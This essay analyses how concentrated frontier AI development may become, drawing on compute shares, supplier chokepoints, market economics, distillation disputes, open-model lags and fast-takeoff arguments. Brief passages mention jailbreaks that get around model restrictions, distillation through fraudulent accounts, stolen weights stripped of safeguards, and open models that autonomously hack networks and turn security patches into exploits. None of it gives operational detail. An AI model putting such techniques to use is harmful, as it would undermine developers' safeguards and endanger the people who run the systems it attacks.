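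OpenAI and Anthropic hold a growing share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled, and Anthropic's probably grew faster still. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with a fifth of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. They would have two fifths after about two and a half years and about four fifths after five. Epoch doesn't present this as a forecast. Such growth would be hard to sustain because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

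### Suppliers that can refuse

The highest scores in Akimitsu's data belong to companies that train no frontier models. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet light machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins processors and memory into a working AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all high-bandwidth memory. Further up the supply chain, China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips.

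These suppliers would gain little leverage by raising prices, at least for the minerals. If an input makes up 0.1 percent of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by only 0.1 percent. A refusal to sell is a greater threat, because a chip that needs gallium cannot be made without it. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Other countries could break China's monopoly by building equipment to recover gallium from the ores used to make aluminium, though this would take time. Akimitsu notes that Western refineries already process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it.

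A monopoly supplier such as ASML could delay or stop someone else's project, but it couldn't use its monopoly to run a government or enforce a constitution. If ASML stopped delivering machines tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep working, so a developer that needed only a few more months could carry on regardless. Over five or ten years, as chips wear out and better ones become necessary, the same refusal could determine which projects survive. Suppliers, and the states with power over them, are therefore relevant actors mainly if the outcome takes years to settle.

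### Which count fits decisive power

The measures differ because they count different things. Releases show how many organisations can build advanced models, and usage shows which models customers choose. Both can matter indirectly, since customers bring in revenue that developers can spend on chips, but neither comes close to measuring a decisive strategic advantage. The better starting point is the number of developers whose capabilities are close to the best, adjusted for the chips each could use in a crisis.

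By that standard, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the strongest contenders in mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had the best models but depended on rented chips. Google's best model was about five months behind, but Google owned more compute than anyone else and could have used much more of it for frontier AI. Meta was a plausible fourth, with a model almost level with Google's and a large stock of its own chips. xAI had more compute than one would expect from its models, but was leasing a large part of it to Anthropic. The Chinese developers had respectable models and, judging by what they owned, little compute, although a government might turn them into one serious contender by pooling their chips and staff.

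If governments took charge of their developers, the count would fall to at most two countries, with the United States well ahead in both models and chips. Akimitsu's score of 5,539 also happens to fit two countries, but it does not mean they are equally powerful.

All the capability rankings cover mainly models that companies have released, so they can understate what a developer has internally. Claude Fable 5, for example, is the same underlying model as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with extra restrictions on requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, these restrictions sent about 8 percent of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic could use the unrestricted system itself. A developer might also keep a much better model private and use it to build the next one. It could then be far ahead of its rivals while the public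 rankings still showed a close race, and there would be fewer contenders than any of these counts suggests.

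## Will rising costs reduce the number of developers?

A frontier model costs billions of dollars to develop, but the developer can then copy it onto more chips for almost nothing. Industries with this cost structure usually have few firms, because a company with many customers can spread its development costs over all of them. Spending on computing for the largest training runs has roughly tripled each year for more than a decade. If that continues while income from AI grows more slowly, some of today's developers will have to merge, find a patron or drop out. If income grows faster than spending, the industry could support more developers.

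### How many firms a market can pay for

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on training new models and $20 a year on computing for each user. With a billion users, it spends a total of $30 per user. A rival with an equally good model and 100 million users spends $120 per user, so it must charge four times as much to break even.

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than several could. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, write this condition as C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity and Q1 and Q2 are the amounts two firms would make. Any product with a fixed cost and a constant running cost per unit meets the condition, because two firms would each pay the fixed cost. A monopoly need not form, however, because both firms can survive if customers pay enough to cover the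 duplicated cost.

The number of developers that can survive is roughly the industry's yearly profit pool divided by each developer's fixed cost. The profit pool is what all developers together earn from customers after paying to run their models, but before paying to develop them. With a pool of $80 billion and a fixed cost of $10 billion, there is room for eight developers. Whether that number rises or falls depends on which of the two grows faster.

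| Year | Pool doubles, cost triples | Firms | Pool triples, cost doubles | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80bn / $10bn | 8 | $80bn / $10bn | 8 |
| 1 | $160bn / $30bn | 5.3 | $240bn / $20bn | 12 |
| 2 | $320bn / $90bn | 3.6 | $720bn / $40bn | 18 |

If the cost grows faster than the pool, about five developers remain after one year and between three and four after two. By the fifth year the pool can pay for only one, and by the sixth it can't pay for any, so the remaining developers would have to slow their spending before then. If the pool grows faster, the same industry can support 18 developers after two years.

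This calculation assumes that the profit pool doesn't depend on the number of firms, but competition usually lowers prices. In a standard textbook model, firms choose how much to sell, customers spend a fixed total, and the profit pool equals that total divided by the number of firms. The number of firms that can survive is the square root of the ratio of customers' spending to each firm's fixed cost. Spending of $640 billion again supports eight firms. If spending doubles and the fixed cost triples each year, six can survive after one year and five after two. The number of firms falls more slowly in this model because each exit weakens competition, which raises prices and helps the remaining firms cover their costs.

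Competition can be much harsher than this. Two firms that sell the same product, and could each serve everyone, may cut prices until neither recovers its fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, thought the AI market was close to this point, with prices barely covering the cost of running the models. An industry like that can't support even two firms for long unless someone other than their customers covers the losses.

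### Spending that grows with the market

Developers choose how much to spend on a model, and they may spend more when there is more to win. The economist John Sutton built a theory of market structure on this idea in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. Technology determines some costs, such as the cost of the smallest efficient factory, and a larger market then has room for more factories. But firms also spend on research and advertising to make their products more attractive. Sutton called these endogenous sunk costs. They are endogenous because firms decide how much to spend, and sunk because a firm that leaves the market can't get the money back.

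If the profit pool in the example doubles to $160 billion, the number of developers may not rise, even if it is still possible to train a decent model for $10 billion. The pool could support 16 developers at that cost, but the existing eight might respond by spending $20 billion each on better models. A newcomer with a $10 billion model would then attract few buyers, and the market would still support only eight developers. Sutton concluded that industries of this type stay concentrated however large the market becomes.

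His argument requires that money can buy quality and that customers will switch to get it. AI developers can certainly buy quality, because scaling laws let them predict how much a model will improve with more training compute. Whether customers will switch depends on what they use the model for. A company looking for flaws in its software may want the best model available, while one sorting emails may be content with a cheap model from last year. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from an American security think tank, treats the future market share of "good enough" AI as an open question.

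*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models the pressure on firms already in the market. Buyers in the model care how an AI system compares with its rivals, so each firm's investment lowers the value of other firms' systems. Even the leader loses value quickly if it stops investing. This result is theoretical, but it fits the industry, where record-setting AI systems typically stay ahead for about seven weeks. A frontier developer therefore can't rely on one excellent system for ten years.

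Sutton's theory suggests that the outcomes in the optimistic half of the table are less likely to last. If developers raise their spending whenever income rises, the cost of competing will soon grow as fast as the profit pool. But the theory gives no reason to expect only one developer to survive. It is compatible with three, five or eight that all keep raising their budgets.

### The natural-monopoly argument

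*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, lists five features to look for in a natural monopoly: interchangeable products, economies of scale, sunk costs, network effects and economies of scope. Economies of scope arise when a firm spreads one fixed cost over several product lines. AI models have unusually large economies of scope because a single model can check computer code, plan a holiday and edit a letter.

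The leading models were also close to interchangeable in 2024. Korinek and Vipra used a ranking in which people compare two models' answers to the same request. OpenAI's best model had about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's and a 58 percent chance of beating the fourth-ranked model, from Anthropic.

The evidence for network effects is weaker. A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people join, as Facebook did. One ChatGPT user gains little when another signs up, although the developer may learn from the new user's conversations. Zhang and Zhang show that such learning can let one firm take the whole market if user data improves models faster than the data goes stale. Korinek and Vipra say that user data is not the main source of better models. Goldstein and Salib argue that developers now improve models mostly by having them practise on hard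 problems in virtual environments that engineers build. If so, a developer with few users but good engineers is at less of a disadvantage than a small social network.

RAND's study treated the cost of running models as less significant than the fixed costs of compute, data and research. This is more accurate for chatbots than for agents, which can work on a task for hours. Second Thoughts' essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that a software engineer with many agents can easily use more AI output in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. If each user in the earlier example needed $500 of computing a year, the large developer's cost would be $510 per user and the small one's would be $600. The small developer's cost would be 18 percent higher, which a better product or a loyal customer base could make up for. Heavy use of agents therefore weakens the natural-monopoly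 argument, although developers still need a great deal of money to secure scarce chips.

Korinek and Vipra argue that rising investment requirements quickly reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But the market is also growing, and they say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster. They add that a leader might increase its advantage by using its own AI to improve its next model. Their first draft, from September 2023, described GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4. This suggests that the forces favouring a single firm can take years to prevail, if they ever do.

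Goldstein and Salib reject the natural-monopoly argument mainly because a developer willing to wait about six months can train an equally good model for a fraction of the price. Competition from these later models may well protect customers from monopoly prices, but it does not fund another developer at the frontier. It could even reduce the number of frontier developers, since cheap imitations take revenue that would otherwise help the leaders recover their costs.

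### What the frontier costs

The compute used to train frontier models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year over the 15 years before Korinek and Vipra's paper. Spending on it grew by a factor of only about 3.1 a year, because chips became cheaper. The final training run for Google's Gemini Ultra cost around $130 million in 2023, excluding earlier experiments. If spending kept growing by a factor of 3.1 a year, a frontier training run would cost about $350 billion in 2030 and more than $1 trillion in 2031, which is more than the whole industry's spending on chips and data centres in 2026. Korinek and Vipra expect growth in training costs to slow eventually, because no sector can outgrow the rest of the economy for ever.

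Data centres already cost enough to keep most newcomers out. A campus that draws one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs roughly $45 billion with its chips and takes one to two years to build. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, two start-ups founded by former OpenAI leaders, had each raised about $2 billion by mid-2025, less than a twentieth of the cost of such a campus. Within a few years, a single developer's campus may draw five gigawatts and cost about $200 billion.

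A better training method would probably not let a newcomer get around this. A method that gives good results on a small budget will usually give better ones on a large budget, and the established developers can copy it while the newcomer is still building its data centre. This happened with models that reason at length before they answer: OpenAI introduced them in 2024, its competitors quickly adopted the technique, and those with the most compute gained the most from it. On this argument, the need for large data centres shuts out almost all entrants, including those with good ideas.

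The argument depends on established developers finding out how the new method works, which a secretive start-up could delay. A newcomer can also rent chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, if a cloud company will supply them. The best counterexample is Elon Musk's xAI. Musk founded it in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the top three models in the ranking that Korinek and Vipra used. They took this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. Entry has become much more expensive since then, and few founders can raise money as easily as Musk.

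If every frontier developer needed a new $200 billion campus every two years, total spending of $1 trillion a year would support ten developers. But the five leading American developers use less than half of all AI compute, so if that share stays similar, five is more realistic. This rough estimate, which would rise with total investment, suggests that rising costs alone would leave a handful of developers for the next few years.

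Whether customers will pay for all this is harder to judge. The market for generative AI was worth about $3 billion in 2023. Investment banks and consultancies have projected that the technology could underpin 7 to 10 percent of the world economy within a decade. Even if all of that became revenue for developers, which is very unlikely, the market would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year, more slowly than training costs have grown.

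In 2026 demand has been rising faster than that. Second Thoughts reports that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, more than tripling each year, and that demand has still outgrown it. Rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips have risen sharply. Meanwhile, the price of a given amount of AI output has fallen. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that its language-model price index dropped by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. After a drop that large, customers would have to buy nearly five times as much to spend the same amount. Zhang and Zhang argue that cheaper AI leads companies to design agents that use far more of it, so total spending rises. The chip shortage is consistent with this.

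Customer spending may therefore be keeping pace with costs for now. But part of that money goes to the owners of scarce chips, and only the rest can pay for the next model, so neither half of the table is a safe assumption.

### What happened in other industries

Many young industries have gone through a shakeout, in which the number of firms falls sharply while output continues to grow. The economist Steven Klepper studied several of these. The United States had about 270 car manufacturers around 1909 and only about ten by 1941. The number of tyre manufacturers reached a similar peak in 1922, and more than half of them had gone within a decade or so. Klepper's explanation resembles the example of the two developers with different numbers of users. A large manufacturer can spread the cost of a better production method over more cars, so it has more reason to invest in research, and smaller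 firms fall further behind until they leave the industry.

Leading-edge chip manufacturing is a closer comparison, because the cost of a factory has risen with each generation of chips. More than 20 companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s. Now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete at that level. The number of companies fell even though demand for chips grew enormously, as Sutton's theory allows.

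The shakeout among digital platforms in the 2000s had a different cause. According to Korinek and Vipra, many companies entered early and lost money for years, each hoping to become the dominant platform, until the losses became unsustainable and one or a few survivors began to earn large profits. Even then, the leader was not always safe. MySpace collapsed soon after Facebook arrived, and TikTok, Pinterest and YouTube have flourished alongside Facebook by offering something different.

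These industries suggest that rising fixed costs can eliminate most competitors but often leave more than one. They are poor evidence for how fast this will happen in AI, since the shakeout in cars took three decades and economists tend to study industries that had shakeouts. Frontier AI also starts with far fewer firms, so a fall from 270 firms to ten is weak evidence about whether five well-funded developers will become two.

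### Mergers and exits among AI developers

Several smaller developers gave up their independence in 2024. In March, Microsoft hired Inflection AI's co-founders and most of its staff and paid the company $650 million in a licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy" because the buyer gets most of the benefits of a takeover without formally buying the company. They think rising investment requirements played an important role in all three.

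None of these companies had the most capable model, so their departure did not reduce the number of leaders. But it removed possible future rivals and moved their staff to companies that were already well funded. It also made entry harder for others, because a new developer often has to hire people from the market leaders and pay them extra to move.

xAI's more recent merger into SpaceX left the number of developers unchanged and gave xAI a larger parent, but the company has since lost important staff and leased much of its compute to Anthropic. A developer can leave the frontier gradually in this way, by renting out its chips, without ever closing down.

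Second Thoughts reports that by the second quarter of 2026, only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model requires: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The essay argues that only OpenAI and Anthropic were getting good results for their money. It cites an informal survey in which fewer than one percent of respondents preferred Google's Gemini for coding, although it warns that the audience may have favoured Anthropic. The argument is too harsh on Google and Meta, whose best models were only about half a year behind the record. But it shows that a company can spend the billions needed to compete at the frontier and still not lead.

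Large technology companies can also make smaller ones drop out sooner. They control much of the computing power, data and distribution that other developers need, as Corrigan (2025) points out in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A cloud company that trains its own models, for instance, could give a rival worse terms. But it would lose a valuable customer, and Amazon and Google have so far invested in Anthropic and rented chips to it.

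### Rivals that can afford to lose money

A developer doesn't have to cover its costs from AI sales if it has another source of money. Google can draw on its search profits. Meta can recover some of its spending through better-targeted advertising, which isn't counted as AI revenue. Governments may also have reasons other than profit to pay. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) describes a range of futures that differ in who pays for training, partly because some people doubt that private companies can raise enough.

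Investors can fund an independent developer for profits many years away. Suppose five developers have an equal chance of winning a business worth $5 trillion. Ignoring delay and risk, it makes sense to invest up to $1 trillion in each, even if none makes a profit today and four will eventually fail. The entry condition should therefore use the profits investors expect, which may be much larger than current profits. This could explain why so many companies entered a market worth $3 billion.

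Outside money is least reliable when several developers depend on the same sources. CNAS warns that circular financing, in which companies in the AI supply chain fund one another's purchases, may increase concentration. For example, a chip company might invest in a developer that then spends the money on its chips. If AI sales disappointed investors, the developer could lose its funding, the chip company could lose a customer, and other developers with similar arrangements could get into trouble at the same time. The number of developers might then fall suddenly after years of stability. A developer can also demand that its investors not fund its rivals, as OpenAI did in its October 2024 funding round.

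A rival only needs enough money to last until the outcome is fixed. If permanent outcomes become possible within five years, patient investors and rich parent companies could plausibly keep four or five developers going until then, even if the market would eventually support only two. If it takes 20 years, developers would probably need either enough revenue from their own customers to cover their costs or government support. A funding slump before then would also affect which developers remain. Google and Meta could use profits from search and advertising to keep training models, while the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, would be more exposed.

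## How fast do followers, open models and new entrants catch up?

A developer that can't afford to build the best AI can still follow those that do. On most tests in 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, were four to ten months behind the best closed ones. One of the strongest open-weight models came from Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu. In 2025 Z.ai and its rival MiniMax together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Whether such followers will matter depends on how they keep up, and on whether lock-in requires the best AI of the day or only AI above a certain level.

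### Papers, staff and rediscovery

When a laboratory publishes a method, its rivals can rebuild it without repeating all the failed experiments. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. But even a company that understood a new model immediately would need perhaps three months for its own training run. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently doesn't teach them everything they need to know. Because the leaders also read papers, including those of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, publication speeds up the whole field more than it closes the gaps within it.

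Researchers who change jobs bring unpublished knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. FutureSearch (2026), a company that uses AI to make forecasts, could confirm that between five and nine senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind were at the start-up Thinking Machines. The leading companies slow this spread of knowledge with generous pay and with garden leave, a period of six to twelve months in which a departing employee may not start work for a competitor. By the time the leave ends, much of what the employee knew may already be in the best open models. Staff also move to the leading companies, which can pay more. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

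Sometimes learning that something can be done is enough for a follower to catch up. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took around a tenth as much compute as training o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

Independent research is also the only way a follower can overtake the leader. A shortage of compute gives smaller developers a reason to try risky methods that use less of it, while a leader loses more if a huge training run fails. But testing ideas also takes compute, and Google and OpenAI made most of the important discoveries behind today's language models. Epoch AI therefore expects innovation to favour the companies with the most compute.

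### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distill them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might well produce.

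Distillation can work very well when the student is not much smaller than the teacher. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97 percent on a mathematics test, and a student with 32 billion parameters scored 94 percent. On harder competition problems, R1 scored 80 percent and the same student scored 73 percent, but a student with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 29 percent. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that, across many kinds of task, distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. To reason well in many different settings, a student still needs its own reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks by trial and error.

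The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell copying from original work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, then said that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Fable, but CyberScoop noted that he didn't explain how the government knew. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). According to ignacyr's personal blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot's defence was that K3 came out only 37 days after Fable. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that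 Moonshot built K3 entirely from Fable, but 37 days might be enough to train it on some of Fable's answers near the end.

K3 did much worse at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models, gave it a simulated attack on a company's network. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) suggests that distillation may explain the difference. This is plausible, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, and a model trained on their outputs can't learn from answers they don't give. But nobody has shown that this is the cause.

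Leading developers now hide their models' full reasoning or show only a summary, to make the models harder to copy. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this defence and found that models trained on the summaries still gained useful abilities. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some foreign developers buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Blocking suspicious accounts doesn't stop this. Copying also goes in the other direction. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used outputs from Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, to produce early training data for its own model.

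Distillation had become ordinary industrial practice in China by November 2026, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 documents in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The article also says distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that the ban reflects both fear of the White House and Zhang's view that a company that copies Claude can keep closing the gap but will struggle to overtake. If he is right, distillation will add close followers but few new leaders.

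### Stolen and downloaded models

A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would immediately have the developer's model. The thief could also remove its safeguards and train other models on its answers without limits. American officials often call covert distillation theft, but their accusations describe less than copying a whole model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a White House memo about proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. This is evidence that rivals extract answers, but it leaves open whether anyone has taken a leading model's weights. A stolen model would also soon be outdated, and the thief would need enough chips to run it.

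An open-weight release gives everyone the same access legally, and the developer can't take it back. Companies change their minds about whether to release weights. Baidu opened ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1. Alibaba and Meta have moved towards closed releases, although Meta has said it will eventually open versions of its new models. How far open models lag therefore depends partly on which companies publish their weights, and a leading developer could eliminate the lag by releasing its best model.

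Anyone who downloads a model still has to run it, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is far too large for a home computer. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) reports that models small enough for consumer hardware match a frontier model's performance within a year.

### Measured lags

The usual way to measure an open model's lag is to find the earliest closed model that performed as well and count the months between their releases. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, and CAISI does it with benchmarks from five fields. The figures for hacking come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AISI. *How far behind are open models* (2026), by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, combines 17 tests.

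| Source | What it compared | Published | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open models, general capability | October 2025 | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open models since January 2026, general capability | May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | May 2026 | about 8 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open models, 9 public tests | 2026 | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open models, 8 private tests | 2026 | 8–10 |
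| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 |

The WeirdML team set a series of target scores on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long open models took to reach each target after a closed model first did. The estimated delay is nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones, probably because some developers train on the public questions or very similar ones. CAISI found a larger difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. The model scored 97 percent on one mathematics contest, compared with 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

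The figures from private tests are the better guide, because a government or company that tried to fix a permanent outcome would face many situations that no public test contains. These figures may be a little too high, because testers often protect their questions by running open Chinese models through outside providers, some of which run them badly.

Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open models may be too low. Epoch AI also reports that open models trailed by eight points on its index, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate. The two figures can differ because the lag in months is measured from when closed models reached the open models' current score. A large jump by the leading closed models therefore widens the gap in points immediately, but the lag in months grows only as time passes without open models matching it.

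It's unclear whether followers are catching up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that Meta took more than a year to match GPT-4 with Llama 3. The WeirdML team's estimate of the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. On hacking tasks, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven months in 2026, but it warned that this narrowing didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Anthropic and OpenAI had made in April. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by as much as 14 months since 2023. A lag of four to ten months is therefore a fair summary of 2026, but it may not last. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese developers will narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, because it expects them to struggle to get enough chips.

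### The falling price of an old capability

Followers also benefit because the compute needed to reach any given capability keeps falling as developers find better algorithms and, above all, better training data. Catch-up efficiency is the factor by which this compute requirement falls each year. Epoch AI has estimated it at about 6x, and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has estimated it at 16x to 60x. A more recent essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2x and 50x.

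The range is so wide because companies rarely reveal how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend. Researchers can choose one level of performance and plot how much compute successive models needed to reach it, but they often have only a handful of models to plot. Or they can fit a statistical model to many systems at once, but this usually requires assuming that all companies have equally good software at any given time.

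Suppose a capability costs $1 billion in training compute today. The next table shows what the same capability would cost later, and what a new frontier model would cost if spending keeps growing by a factor of 3.1 a year.

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability at 6x | $1bn | $170m | $28m |
| Same capability at 10x | $1bn | $100m | $10m |
| Same capability at 60x | $1bn | $17m | $0.3m |
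| New frontier model | $1bn | $3.1bn | $9.6bn |

After one year, a well-funded start-up could pay for the old capability at any of these rates, and many universities could at 60x. The real cost would be higher, because these figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

The same numbers help explain why companies with little compute stay so close. Let *k* be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, *g* the catch-up efficiency, and *s* the factor by which the follower's training budget grows each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after log *k* / log (*g* × *s*) years. With a tenfold gap and budgets that grow fourfold a year, roughly the historical rate for frontier models, the delay is nearly nine months if *g* is 6, seven and a half months if it is 10, and five months if it is 60. These delays are close to the measured lags. A hundredfold gap would only double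 them, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the gap.

This calculation is probably too favorable to the follower, because some improvements help most at large scale. In one set of experiments described in the Epoch AI essay, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about six times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A follower with less compute would gain less from such an improvement. Part of the measured efficiency also comes from distillation, so followers would lose some of it if the leaders stopped selling access to their best models.

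### A fixed level or the frontier

All of these lags measure how long followers take to reach a level that the leaders have already passed, so a follower could match every model within four months of its release and never have the best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates this with figures from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, matching an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Fable 5 had already reached 60.

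Some forms of lock-in require only a fixed level of AI capability. A government that wanted AI police to enforce a constitution at home would need systems that were capable and loyal enough for the job, whether or not a foreign company had better ones. Once such systems existed, more governments could afford to train them every year, and soon almost all of them could. Each government would still have to pay for enough chips to run a whole police force.

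Worldwide dominance depends on relative strength. A country with last year's AI might control its own population but lose a conflict with one that had this year's. The actors able to impose an outcome on everyone would be the leader and any followers close enough to resist it. How close followers must be depends on the speed of takeoff, and on whether knowledge still leaks out once AI systems do most of the research.

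A follower might also be able to prevent a lock-in even if it could never create one. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company's network in one of its ten attempts, so it can probably break into small, poorly defended systems without human help. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, the open model it places six to seven months behind on hacking, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. An institution that wanted permanent control would have to defend itself against everyone with models like these, including people who could never train one. As such models spread, the number of actors who can disrupt a permanent order may therefore grow much faster than the number who can create one.

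### New laboratories

Most of the followers so far are established companies. In October 2026 the highest-scoring open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' index came from the phone maker Xiaomi. It scored 46, compared with 54 to 58 for the top five models. Start-ups with famous founders have done worse. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had two models on the index, scoring 25 and 26.

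Several other new laboratories had no model to test. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had released no models, papers or products. Neither had Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Its founder, David Silver, previously led reinforcement learning at DeepMind. Discovery Loop, whose founders include longtime Google engineer Jeff Dean, aims to automate machine-learning experiments and doesn't plan to build general chatbots.

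FutureSearch has forecast when some of these start-ups might reach the frontier. It gives Reflection AI, which has about 320 employees, a 10 percent chance by June 2028, 25 percent by September 2029 and 50 percent by October 2031. Its median date for Ineffable is in 2036. It also gives a substantial chance that a laboratory never reaches the frontier, often because a larger company buys it first. These forecasts are rough, because AI systems produce them and have little evidence about laboratories that publish nothing. xAI reached the top group much faster than the forecasts predict for these start-ups, but it did so in 2024, when entry was far cheaper. If permanent outcomes become possible before 2030, the forecasts imply that few of today's start-ups will be at the frontier by then.

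### The pauses of 2026

Followers can also catch up if the leaders pause. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and Anthropic paused some of its own for several weeks, both for safety reasons. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models.

The lags measured since then show no clear narrowing. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months for hacking is at the upper end of the range AISI reported in July. In September, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly. Neither result rules out a small effect, because the tests differ and a pause in training doesn't affect the measured lag until the delayed model would otherwise have come out.

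Pauses this short should have only a small effect. Even if followers continued at full speed, a two-week pause could take at most two weeks off a six-month lead, and none of these tests could detect so small a change. A six-month pause could let a follower catch up with the leader, but only if the follower could advance on its own. A company that relied on distillation would match the leader's last public model and then have nothing newer to copy.

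## Could one project pull away from all others in a fast takeoff?

At the 2026 pace of progress, a developer four months behind the leader is a close rival, but it would be outclassed if the leader's AI took over the research and made years of progress in those four months. The oldest argument for a single winner starts from this possibility.

### The argument for a single winner

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument is about machines overtaking humans, and it would work just as well if fifty developers owned such machines.

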